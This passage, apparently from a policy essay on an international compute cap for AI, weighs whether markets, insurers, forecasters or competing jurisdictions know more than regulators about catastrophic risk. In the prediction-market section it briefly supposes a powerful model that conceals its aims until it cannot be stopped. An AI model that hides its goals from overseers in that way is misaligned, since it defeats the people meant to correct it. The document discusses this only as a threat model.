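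Other agreements have a mixed record. Officials loosened the computer thresholds year after year, mostly because they thought they could no longer control the machines. The London Protocol's members allowed carbon storage once they judged that companies could do it safely. The UN commission reclassified cannabis, but very late. In each case, somebody could say what they were losing. Exporters could count lost sales, and patients could describe the medicine they wanted.

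Whaling is a clearer example of a ratchet. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial hunting and promised to reconsider by 1990. Its scientists later developed a cautious method for setting catch limits and found that some populations of minke whale were plentiful. The ban is still in force, partly because lifting it takes a three-quarters majority. Many members also now oppose whaling however many whales there are, so better information about whale numbers can't change their position.

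AI developers would be a powerful lobby for raising a compute cap, so it might well loosen, but it is less certain that it would loosen for good reasons. No one can directly test a model that nobody is allowed to build, whereas scientists can measure the ozone layer without anyone releasing CFCs and count whales without hunting them. A treaty could permit a few supervised training runs above the cap, much as the Montreal Protocol permitted CFCs for inhalers, and use the results to revise the cap. Those runs would produce some of the missing evidence, but they would also create the models that the cap was meant to prevent.

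## Do markets know more than regulators about catastrophic risks?

The knowledge objection holds only if markets know more than the authority that would set a compute cap. The authority might have to guess, but without a cap the decisions fall to developers, investors and insurers, who may be guessing too. This comparison matters most for tail risks, which are very unlikely events with very large losses, because a cap is supposed to prevent them.

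Share prices sometimes reflect new information very quickly. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up after launch. By the end of that day, shares in Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had fallen by about 12%, compared with about 3% for the other main contractors. A presidential commission took more than four months to report that a seal in a booster had failed. The economists Michael Maloney and Harold Mulherin later studied the trading but never established whose knowledge had moved the price. But the market reaction came after the accident. Investors had no warning from the share price beforehand, even though Thiokol's engineers had worried about the seals for months.

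### What a price needs

A price can reflect knowledge of a danger only if someone who has that knowledge can profit from it. To collect the money, both they and whoever owes it to them must survive the event. Similar events must also happen often enough that people who judge them badly lose money and either learn from it or leave the market.

Market prices can't show how likely traders think human extinction is. A contract that pays $100 if humanity dies out within ten years should be worth nothing to anyone, whether they think the chance is one in a million or one in two, because no winner could spend the money. The opposite contract, which pays $100 if humanity survives, is worth the same to an optimist and a pessimist, because it pays in every case where its owner is alive. American share prices fell only a few per cent during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Investors may have thought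 nuclear war was unlikely, or that selling their shares wouldn't help them if it came.

A smaller catastrophe leaves most people alive to collect their profits, but the other conditions may still fail. The historian Niall Ferguson found that London bond prices hardly reflected the danger of a European war until the last week of July 1914. No war had involved all the great powers for a century, so investors had little to learn from. When war came, the London Stock Exchange closed for five months, and anyone who had foreseen it had to wait to trade on it.

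| Event | Can someone profit from foreseeing it? | Can they collect? | Enough past cases to learn from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Major nuclear accident | Yes | Up to a point | Hardly |
| AI disaster costing trillions | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Human extinction | Only if others take fright first | No | No |

### Extinction and interest rates

People can bet on extinction indirectly by saving less. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise if investors expected AI to wipe out humanity.

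Suppose lenders want 2% a year when they are sure of surviving, and then come to believe that everyone has a 1% chance of dying each year. Repayment is worth something to them only in the other 99% of cases. To be as well off on average as before, they need a rate r at which

(1 − 0.01) × (1 + r) = 1.02.

That makes r about 3.03%, so a 1% yearly chance of extinction adds about one percentage point.

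Explosive growth would also raise rates, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Economists express this with the Ramsey rule,

r = ρ + g/σ,

where ρ measures impatience, g is the growth of consumption and σ is people's willingness to move spending from one year to another. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30%, which Chow and his co-authors use as their benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31%.

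Long-term real interest rates were low when Chow and colleagues first made the argument, so they concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, a 2025 post on the economics blog *Marginal Revolution*, objected that the effect of growth on rates depends on the form growth takes. If AI produced new goods that people badly wanted, for example, an extra dollar might stay valuable however rich they became. They would then keep saving, and rates might not rise. The prospect of extinction would still raise rates.

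An investor who expects a catastrophe can make money before it happens if real interest rates rise. If the real yield on a bond with a single payment due in 30 years rises from 3% to 4%, its price falls by about 25%, and anyone who has bet against the bond gains. But the bet depends on other investors becoming alarmed in time, so it earns nothing if the disaster comes without warning. Borrowing to spend now is not much better, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% must still plan to repay the loan in the other 90% of cases.

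The signal would also be small. A 10% chance of extinction, spread evenly over the next 30 years, would add about 0.35 percentage points to the 30-year rate. Phillips (2026), in *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive*, reports that the five-year real yield rose by more than that, 0.66 points, in the month to late September.

Real rates have in fact risen a good deal. In August 2026 the American government sold 30-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest in nearly 25 years according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). Analysts disagree about the cause:

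- Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that many investors blame borrowing. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, while the American government was running a deficit of about 6% of GDP.
- A JPMorgan strategist quoted by Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, thinks investors may expect an AI productivity boom.
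- Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026).
- Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits. When AI shares fell sharply in early November, the yield that investors expected on ten-year bonds a decade from now did not fall with them.

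One week of trading is weak evidence for Brooks's view. But if specialists can't agree on whether the rise comes from AI or the budget, a regulator can hardly infer a probability of extinction from it. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said that rates suggest markets don't expect 30% growth soon, but that growth of 5% instead of 2% or 3% would be hard to detect. The interview was recorded in March, when the 30-year real rate was 2.75%.

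### How bond yields move when a new model appears

Economists can avoid some of this confusion by looking at the days around AI news. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bonds around model releases in 2023 and 2024. Their July 2026 version extends the study to 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Under the theory of Chow and his co-authors, yields should rise on such news. They fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

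To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates. Chance would produce such a result about 4% of the time, counting 15 trading days on each side of a release and allowing for the many bonds they tested. With 30 days on each side, the figure was 13%, which is not strong evidence. The pattern was clearer for the 17 releases around which the median forecast for general AI on the site Metaculus moved to an earlier date. Yields barely moved around the other 13 releases.

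A simple model can convert these falls into changes in investors' beliefs. On average, each release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the perceived yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the fall in the chance of an extreme outcome would total 2.93 points, so investors would have had to start with an estimate of nearly 3% a year. That is hard to reconcile with the low interest rates of the time.

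Andrews and Farboodi also test whether extinction risk could explain all of their results. If everyone died, ordinary bonds and inflation-protected bonds would be equally worthless, so a change in the chance of extinction should not alter the ratio of their prices. The ratio did change at longer maturities, so something besides the chance of extinction must also have changed.

Several economists have proposed reasons why AI might lower bond yields. Caleb Maresca suggests that AI shifts wealth to shareholders, so holders of safe bonds expect to be poorer and save more. A year earlier, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), he had argued that competition for wealth before transformative AI would push rates up. Ricardo Caballero proposes that the gains go to rich households, which save more of their income. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury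 Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer a more optimistic explanation, in which faster growth improves the government's finances and makes its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi doubt this because the cost of insuring against an American default hardly changed. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones.

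Investors seem to react to news about AI, but a regulator who wanted to use their knowledge would first have to choose between conflicting theories about whether falling yields are a good sign.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance gives a more direct price for danger, and catastrophe bonds are the best example. An insurer worried about Florida hurricanes sells a bond and puts the money in a trust. Investors get their money back with high interest unless a hurricane of the specified kind strikes, in which case the insurer keeps it. Suppose experts give the bond a 2% yearly chance of being wiped out and investors demand 6% more than the safe rate. The extra interest covers the expected loss and rewards investors for bearing the risk, so anyone can see roughly how dangerous they think the coast is. Because the money is held in a trust, the insurer can always collect, and both sides can use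 a long record of storms to judge the odds.

The method worked less well for pandemics, which have a shorter record. In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds that would pay poor countries after a serious outbreak. Payment required a 12-week wait and a minimum number of deaths in more than one country. The bonds paid out roughly $130 million for Covid-19, but only in the spring of 2020, after the virus had spread around the world. Payment conditions for an AI disaster would be even harder to define in advance.

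So far, insurers have responded to AI largely by excluding it from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has introduced three optional clauses for general liability policies, according to Policyholder Pulse. The broadest excludes injury and property damage arising from generative AI. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) says that insurers are moving very quickly to limit their exposure. According to Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap*, some go further than the standard wording and exclude any claim that involves AI. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) mentions cyber insurance and cover for company directors as policies that may still pay.

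These exclusions mostly concern ordinary claims, such as a chatbot libelling someone, so they aren't forecasts of catastrophe. But insurers depend on losses being roughly independent, and one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of customers in the same week. An exclusion also gives a regulator much less information than a high premium would, because it doesn't put a price on the risk.

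The state stands behind the worst nuclear accidents, and the price of insurance leaves them out. In 1957 American insurers would cover a reactor for only $60 million. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped liability at the combined $560 million. Operators now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site and must contribute to a shared fund after a large accident, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide who pays for anything beyond that. Japan put no limit on an operator's liability, but the owner of the Fukushima plant had arranged cover of only 120 billion yen. Compensation after the 2011 accident passed ten trillion yen, and the government had to rescue the company.

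### What a bankrupt developer can't pay

Dickinson and other critics of regulation prefer liability. It uses scattered knowledge well, because a developer who must pay for any harm has a reason to use everything it knows about its own system. But in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell showed that when the harm exceeds what the injurer owns, the injurer takes too little care, does too much of the risky activity and has less reason to buy insurance.

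Suppose a training run has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $50 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion. A developer worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100 million, or 2% of the total. A $1 billion safety measure that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $2.5 billion, but it would reduce the developer's expected loss by just $50 million. A well-informed developer that cares only about its owners' money would not buy it.

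The developer may know more than any regulator and still make the worse decision. Shavell described this trade-off in 1984, when he compared liability with safety regulation. Superior private knowledge favours liability, while an inability to pay for the harm favours regulation, and both considerations apply strongly to advanced AI.

As a remedy, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts impose punitive damages when an AI system causes a harm that its developer can pay for but that could easily have been far worse. He would also require developers to carry insurance. In the example above, the damages would have to make up for the $4.9 billion of expected harm that the developer ignores. If the project has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident of this kind, the award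 would have to be $490 billion.

The remedy works only if such warnings are common. If the chance of a smaller accident is only 1 in 1,000, the award has to be $4.9 trillion, which the developer can't pay either. For a company of this size to be able to pay, warnings must be about 49 times as likely as the catastrophe. The court also has to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen, which the regulator couldn't do, though the court would have a real accident to study and two sides with reasons to produce evidence. Weil's proposal would therefore improve incentives to prevent dangers that grow gradually, but do little about a system that causes no smaller accidents before a disaster.

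### Forecasters instead of traders

If nobody can trade on extinction, a regulator could ask good forecasters instead. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 89 superforecasters, who have excellent records on ordinary political and economic questions, and 80 experts, many of them specialists in particular dangers. They spent months trying to change one another's minds. The table shows their median estimates for the period up to 2100; the experts in the last two rows are AI specialists.

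| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.4% | 3% |

The gap hardly narrowed during the tournament. Prizes were also hard to award, because no one could wait until 2100 to find out who deserved them. The organisers partly rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts, which encourages careful thought but rewards knowing other people's opinions.

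A follow-up published in 2024 brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Both groups expected any evidence arriving by 2030 to close only a small part of the gap.

The institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts in 2025 and found that neither superforecasters nor experts had been clearly more accurate overall, and that both had underestimated AI progress. On average, the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. An AI reached it that July. This favours the experts on AI progress, but the study found no clear link between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of extinction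 risk, so a regulator can't use these records to decide which group to believe about extinction.

### The regulator's own ignorance

Martin Weitzman, who made the best case for a firm cap in his comparison of caps and taxes, also gave the starkest account of how little an authority can know about disasters. His dismal theorem, from a 2009 paper on climate change, concerns how much people should give up today to be sure of having a little more after a possible disaster.

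An extra dollar is worth more to someone who has lost nearly everything. Under one common assumption, a person left with a tenth of today's consumption values that dollar 100 times as much as they do today, and a person left with a hundredth values it 10,000 times as much. The importance of extreme losses therefore depends on whether, as losses get larger, their probability falls faster than the value of an extra dollar rises.

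| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Chance (fat tail) | Chance × value | Chance (thinner tail) | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |

The contributions add up to little more than 1 with the thinner tail, but with the fat tail each worse disaster contributes ten times as much as the one before, so the total has no limit. Society should then pay almost anything for protection. Weitzman argued that we should expect fat tails when people have to estimate the odds of extreme events from limited data. No authority could tell these two tails apart by observation, because it would have to observe disasters that have never happened.

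William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and a pioneer of climate economics, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and the value of an extra dollar must rise without limit as people approach having nothing. He pointed out that people don't act as if money becomes infinitely valuable in this way, since they accept small risks of enormous disasters, such as a large asteroid strike, without spending everything they have on prevention. He also argued that people can learn as they go and change course, though this argument is weaker for a disaster that arrives suddenly and leaves no survivors.

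Weitzman accepted that an analyst can avoid an infinite answer by limiting the value placed on survival, but the result then depends heavily on that limit. Later work on AI has the same problem. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how much extinction risk is worth accepting in return for faster growth, and finds the answer extremely sensitive to how much people are assumed to dislike risk.

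Regulators therefore can't estimate the probability of extinction any better than investors can. But that doesn't make the market's decision right, because developers who ignore 98% of the expected harm are not making a decentralised estimate of it.

### Could prediction markets help?

Markets deserve more trust than regulators on dangers that are frequent enough, and small enough, for someone to cover the losses, such as storms and, in time, perhaps ordinary software failures. They also reveal the benefits of AI well, since customers pay for those every day. But share prices and chip prices reflect much of what a compute cap would cost and very little of the worst harm it might prevent, so an authority that followed only prices would tend to set the cap too high or have none.

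A prediction market, in which people buy and sell contracts that pay out if some event occurs, could supply some of the missing information. The contracts need to end soon, because at a real interest rate of 3%, a guaranteed $1 in 2100 is worth only about 11 cents today, and few people would tie up their money that long unless the market paid them interest. The event should also be one that the exchange would survive. Traders could sensibly bet on whether a cyberattack using AI will cause more than $100 billion of damage by 2030, or on how far the compute needed for a given ability will fall next year. The second contract would be especially useful to an authority that has to keep lowering its compute cap.

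It is harder to use betting markets to estimate how a cap would affect the risk of disaster. Suppose one contract pays out if a large AI disaster follows a low cap and another pays out if one follows a high cap. The first might be more expensive simply because governments would choose a low cap only after alarming news. Hanson's scheme for choosing policies through betting markets has to overcome this problem.

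These contracts wouldn't give a price for extinction either. An authority could infer something about the risk of extinction from the odds of smaller disasters, but it would need a theory of how the two are connected. For a danger like a powerful model that conceals its aims until it can't be stopped, there might be no smaller disasters to bet on.

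## What does competition between jurisdictions provide?

Even if neither markets nor regulators can reliably estimate the odds of a catastrophe, governments can make different choices and compare the results. Economists who value competition between governments usually see three benefits in it. People can move to a place whose rules suit them (sorting). Rulers who fear that people or capital will leave have a reason to govern better (discipline). Governments that try different policies can find out which ones work (discovery). A country can have one of these benefits without the others. For example, someone who would never emigrate still gains if her government copies a better policy from abroad.

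### Choosing a town

In the 1950s the economists Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave argued that no market could settle how much a government should spend on public goods such as police protection. If people's taxes depend on what they say they want, they will ask for too little and hope that others pay. Another economist, Charles Tiebout, replied in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) that towns can escape this problem. He compared a family leaving the city to a shopper. The family picks a suburb partly for its schools, parks and taxes, and by moving there it reveals what it wants.

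His model needs seven assumptions:

1. People can move freely and will go wherever suits them best.
2. They know what every town provides and what it charges.
3. They have a large number of towns to choose from.
4. Nobody has to live near a job, because everyone lives on dividends.
5. No town's services help or harm its neighbours.
6. Each package of services has a best size of town, at which it costs least per person.
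7. Towns below that size try to attract people, and towns above it try to shed them.

Tiebout makes the sixth assumption because some resource in each town is in fixed supply. In his example, a town has 600 yards of beach and its 13,000 residents want 500, so it can't take in another 13,000 people who want the same. They must settle for their second choice, but they lose little if there are many similar towns.

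Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, showed how heavily the theory relies on its special assumptions. In a rigorous version, the public goods are essentially private ones. When Bewley relaxed the assumptions, people in the model sometimes never settled, or settled in a wasteful pattern. The evidence on what people actually do is mixed, according to Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*. One study found that people moved into areas where toxic industrial pollution had fallen. In another, researchers expected towns to grow more different as like-minded people gathered together, but found that they had become more alike.

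Tiebout thought his argument was weaker for American states than for towns. It must be weaker still for countries, since there are only about 200 of them and visas, languages and jobs keep most people at home. Fewer than 4% of the world's people live outside the country where they were born. AI researchers and investors move more easily, but moving does not help the people who stay behind or protect anyone from a danger that crosses borders.

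### The threat of leaving

The economist Albert Hirschman asked when the threat of leaving makes an organisation improve. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he distinguished exit, or leaving, from voice, or complaint and protest. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives their complaints time to work. Nigeria's railways had puzzled him because they stayed bad even though lorries were taking their business. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts his explanation that the firms with most reason to complain had switched to lorries early, and that railway managers didn't much mind losing the revenue because the government subsidised the railways.

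Rulers may even be glad to see their critics go. Washington Monthly quotes Hirschman's observation that those who run a "lazy monopoly" may want to let awkward critics leave. In 1980, for example, Fidel Castro let about 125,000 Cubans sail to Florida. But leaving can also encourage protest. When East Germans fled through Hungary in 1989, many who stayed protested, and Hirschman later wrote that exit and voice had together brought down the regime.

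Governments tend to take the loss of capital more seriously. In autumn 1987 West Germany announced a 10% tax on interest, to be deducted before savers received it. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn reports in *The New Systems Competition* (2004) that long-term investment brought a net DM 3 billion into the country in the year before the announcement, and that DM 95 billion left in the year after. The government abandoned the tax four months after introducing it. This discipline came from savers who could move their money. Sinn also reports that the share of tax revenue raised from wages in rich countries rose from 45% to nearly 60% over several decades, which he blames on the mobility of capital.

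There is some evidence that competition restrains politicians where voters have little control over them. Agrawal and colleagues describe research on Swiss municipalities, some of which let residents vote directly on taxes while others leave more to elected officials. Where officials had more say, taxes were lower in areas divided into many small municipalities. This pattern disappeared where residents voted directly, perhaps because they were already restraining their governments.

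Voters can also judge their government by comparing it with others, without having to move. Timothy Besley and Anne Case found that American governors who raised taxes were less likely to lose office over it if neighbouring states had raised theirs too. Voters seemed to use the neighbouring states' taxes to judge whether the rise was their own governor's fault.

### Trying policies and comparing them

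Hayek made the best-known case for competition as a means of discovery in a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (English translation 2002). He thought competition was worth having only because its results are unpredictable, just as nobody would hold a race if they already knew who would win. For the same reason, nobody can check whether competition has found the best answer in a particular case. People can only compare societies that rely on competition with those that don't, and he thought the historical record strongly supported competition.

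Hayek's lecture is about firms and workers. He stressed that competition forces people to imitate improvements, because a firm that ignores a better method loses its customers. The argument is weaker for governments, which can ignore a neighbour's success for decades.

Americans have long made a similar claim about their states. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, trace it to Justice Louis Brandeis's remark in 1932 that states can serve as "laboratories". Wallace Oates, an economist at the University of Maryland, calls the idea "laboratory federalism" in *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism* (1999). His best example is the market in permits to emit sulphur, which Congress created in 1990 to reduce acid rain. In *Environmental Federalism*, he doubts Congress would have tried such a market if state and local governments hadn't already run permit markets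 and exposed some of their faults.

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of what discovery is worth. Suppose the quality of an untried policy follows a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. An average policy scores 0, about two thirds score between −1 and 1, and only about one in 44 scores above 2. If n governments each try a policy, the best score they can expect is

E(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

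where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that one policy scores below x. For the best score to be x, one of the n trials must score x and all the others must score less.

| Number of trials | Expected best, all independent | Expected best, largely copied | Expected best, all identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.93 | 0 |
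| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0 |

The first few trials raise the expected best score the most. Going from one trial to five adds 1.16, while the next fifteen add only 0.70. In the "largely copied" column, three quarters of the variance in quality comes from features that all the policies share, which halves the expected best score. Twenty governments that imitate one another this much therefore have a lower expected best score than five that choose their policies independently.

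While twenty trials are running, the average country still has a policy worth 0, and the other countries gain only if they copy the winner once the results are in. If governments copy one another earlier, they lose the information the trials would have provided.

A single authority could try five policies in turn and go back to the best, which also gives 1.16. But if each trial took five years, it would need 25 years to do what five governments could do in five. A single authority could also try different policies in different regions at once, as Cai and Treisman point out. Separate governments may experiment too little, because each suffers the losses from its own failures while its neighbours can copy its successes without taking the same risk.

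Career concerns can also affect how much politicians experiment with policy. In *The Role of Electoral Incentives for Policy Innovation*, Bernecker, Boyer and Gathmann studied American welfare policy before and after the 1996 reform. They found that governors with strong electoral support experimented less than those with little, and that governors who couldn't run again experimented more than those seeking re-election.

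The calculation also assumes that everyone can see which policy worked best. If luck affects the results as much as quality does, the policy that looks best in twenty trials is worth 1.32 on average instead of 1.87. With American welfare reform, the best policy may have been even harder to identify. Gelbach argues that states changed so many things at once, without proper comparison groups, that they left a "crazyquilt" of programmes from which researchers could learn little. The economic boom of the late 1990s made it harder still to tell what the reforms had done. Finally, the bell curve covers only how a policy turns out for the country that tried it, and leaves out any harm to outsiders.

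### Divided Europe and united China

Historians have also argued for competition by comparing Europe with China. For most of the past two thousand years one empire ruled most of China, while no one reunited Europe after Rome fell. In *The European Miracle* (1981), Eric Jones argued that rivalry between Europe's states limited the damage any one ruler could do. When Portugal refused to fund Columbus's voyage, he got the money from Spain. When the Ming court gave up Admiral Zheng He's great fleets in the 1430s, China had no rival court to take them over.

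Joel Mokyr, in *A Culture of Growth* (2016), applies this to ideas. A thinker in trouble at home could often find protection elsewhere, as John Locke did in Holland. But Mokyr thinks fragmentation helped because European scholars also formed a single community, writing to one another and reading the same books. Without that community, each country would have had to make every discovery for itself. Walter Scheidel goes furthest in *Escape from Rome* (2019), arguing that modern economic growth depended on nobody rebuilding the Roman Empire.

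The economists Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng tried to explain in 2018 why China tended to be unified and Europe divided. China faced a severe threat from one direction, the steppe to the north, and a single large state could meet it best. Europe faced smaller threats from several sides. In their model, the united empire taxed its people less in peacetime than the rival European states did, because each of those states had to pay for its own defence. This result is contrary to the expectation that competition keeps taxes down. But the empire was also more fragile, because one successful invasion could bring down all of it.

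This history is hard to use as evidence for several reasons. India was divided for long periods and did not industrialise. Europe had been divided for more than a thousand years before its growth took off, so division can't have been enough by itself. Kenneth Pomeranz argues that the richest part of China was about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century, and that coal and land in the Americas explain much of the gap that followed. Rivalry also led to wars, and the Thirty Years' War alone killed perhaps a fifth or more of the people of the Holy Roman Empire. Finally, the comparison rests on only two cases, which differed in hundreds of ways.

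China ran a better-documented trial more recently. In 1980 the government made Shenzhen, a largely rural area of some 300,000 people next to Hong Kong, a special economic zone where foreign firms could invest and employers had more freedom over hiring and pay. In 1984 it opened fourteen more coastal cities to foreign investment. In 1987 Shenzhen auctioned a right to use land, which the constitution did not allow until China amended it the following year. By 2020 Shenzhen had more than 17 million people.

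One national government authorised this trial, so discovery doesn't strictly require sovereign rivals. But Shenzhen owed a lot to its rival next door, Hong Kong. In the late 1970s large numbers of people were fleeing there from the province, and local officials could see across the border how much richer their former neighbours had become. Without a place like Hong Kong for comparison, a world government probably wouldn't have seen the need for the trial.

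Shenzhen also had advantages that inland cities lacked, so its success exaggerated what the same policies would do elsewhere. Shaoda Wang and David Yang studied more than 600 Chinese policy trials and found that this problem was common. Over 80% of the trials took place in areas more developed than average, and local officials put in extra effort that nobody could repeat across the country. The central government didn't fully allow for either when it judged the results.

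### Does competition revive market failure?

Sinn's main objection to competition between states is that they have, on the whole, taken on the tasks that markets handled badly, so making them compete like firms is likely to bring back the original failure. He calls this the Selection Principle.

Sinn's clearest example is bank regulation. People who lend to a bank can't easily tell how much risk it is taking, so banks are tempted to take too much, and governments set minimum reserves to stop them. Suppose a looser rule would let a country's banks earn 10 more but cost their lenders 15. If foreigners do 60% of the lending, lenders at home lose only 6, so the country gains 4 while the world loses 5. Every other country has the same incentive to loosen its rules, and the result is what Sinn calls a competition of laxity. A country gains this way only while foreign lenders can't judge the quality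 of each country's rules, and he thinks they usually can't.

Oates and Robert Schwab described conditions under which the slide doesn't happen. In *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988), towns compete for investment by choosing a tax on capital and a limit on pollution. A looser limit brings in factories and raises wages, but the voters who earn those wages also breathe the air. They therefore loosen the limit only as long as they value the extra income more than the cleaner air, as an ideal planner would. They also choose not to tax capital. The result no longer holds if the town does tax capital, because each new factory then brings in revenue as well as wages, and voters accept too much pollution to get that revenue. It can also fail when residents have different interests.

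Oates and Schwab's towns choose well because the people who decide also suffer the harm, whereas much of the harm in Sinn's example falls on foreigners. *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* makes a similar distinction. It rejects the race to the bottom as a general argument for national minimum standards but accepts that pollution crossing state borders can justify them.

Oates wrote in *Thinking about Environmental Federalism* that there was little systematic evidence of a race to the bottom, and that theory does not show how large the distortion would be. When the Reagan administration gave American states more control over pollution in the 1980s, John List and Shelby Gerking found no general decline in environmental quality. The case against competition is stronger for taxes on capital. The United States cut its corporate tax rate from 46% to 34% in 1986, and many countries followed.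 According to Sinn, the average tax burden on American companies operating in western Europe fell by more than 12 percentage points in six years.

Sinn warns that a central authority may well do worse than competing governments. He distinguishes this competition for mobile capital from an older kind, in which governments with largely closed borders watched one another and imitated what worked. He thought the older kind had produced good results, including the defeat of communism, and feared that the new kind would destroy them. His argument is therefore a strong objection to the claim that competition disciplines governments, but it hardly weakens the claim that competition helps them discover what works.

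### Do regulators already copy one another?

If all governments already regulate alike, competition between them produces very little discovery for a world rule to remove. Hanson suggests something close to this uniformity in *The World Forager Elite*, on Overcoming Bias. He was reading a book that attributed the demise of nuclear power and private aircraft to American regulation, and wondered why no other country had seized the opportunity. His answer is that influential people around the world talk to one another, reach a consensus and press regulators to follow it. A regulator who fails while doing something unusual gets far more blame than one who fails along with everyone else. Hanson compares this way of reaching consensus to a band of foragers settling a dispute by gossip.

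He gives examples, including radio spectrum, aviation and the sudden worldwide turn to lockdowns in 2020, but doesn't test the claim systematically. He also overstates some of them. Sweden avoided a general lockdown. He described governments everywhere as rejecting trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers with the virus, but Britain later ran one. Three technologies give a better idea of how far he is right.

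| Technology | Permissive policies | Restrictive policies | Did countries copy one another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | France gets about two thirds of its electricity from it, and China has built dozens of reactors since 2000 | Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, and Austria finished a plant and then voted in 1978 never to start it | Mostly no |
| Cloning babies | No government has openly encouraged it | Dozens of countries have banned it | Yes |
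| Genetically modified crops | The United States, Brazil and Argentina grow them on a huge scale | The European Union has allowed almost none | Within blocs |

The history of nuclear power largely contradicts Hanson's argument. Countries made opposite choices about whether to build reactors, and others could have learned from the results. Reactor construction costs rose steeply in the United States from the late 1960s but fell in South Korea. His case is stronger on the details of safety, because most countries follow the same international advice to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. He also concedes that the link with nuclear weapons may have led the great powers to pressure other countries.

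Human cloning fits his account much better. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, governments that agreed on little else banned the cloning of babies. China joined them, though some people had predicted it would not. Yet they may have agreed because the answer was fairly obvious. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 cloned eggs, and hardly any parent would accept those odds for a child. Governments disagreed where the benefits were less remote. Britain allows scientists to clone embryos for research, but Germany forbids it.

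Genetically modified crops show that differing rules can produce good evidence without having much effect on policy. A 2014 meta-analysis of 147 studies by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that these crops had on average raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37%, but European policy barely changed. Several African governments also kept the crops out, partly because they feared losing European customers, so trade influenced them more than talk among elites did.

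Imitation thus varies widely by subject, and it seems strongest where a moral objection is strong and few people stand to gain. Hanson concludes that the world has far too few policy experiments. If he is right, a global treaty would probably destroy less variety than its critics fear, though it would make the remaining variety illegal. A treaty could also be harder to change than elite opinion, since amending it may need the consent of a hundred governments, while elite opinion can shift in a few weeks, as it did in 2020.

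### Rival rules for AI

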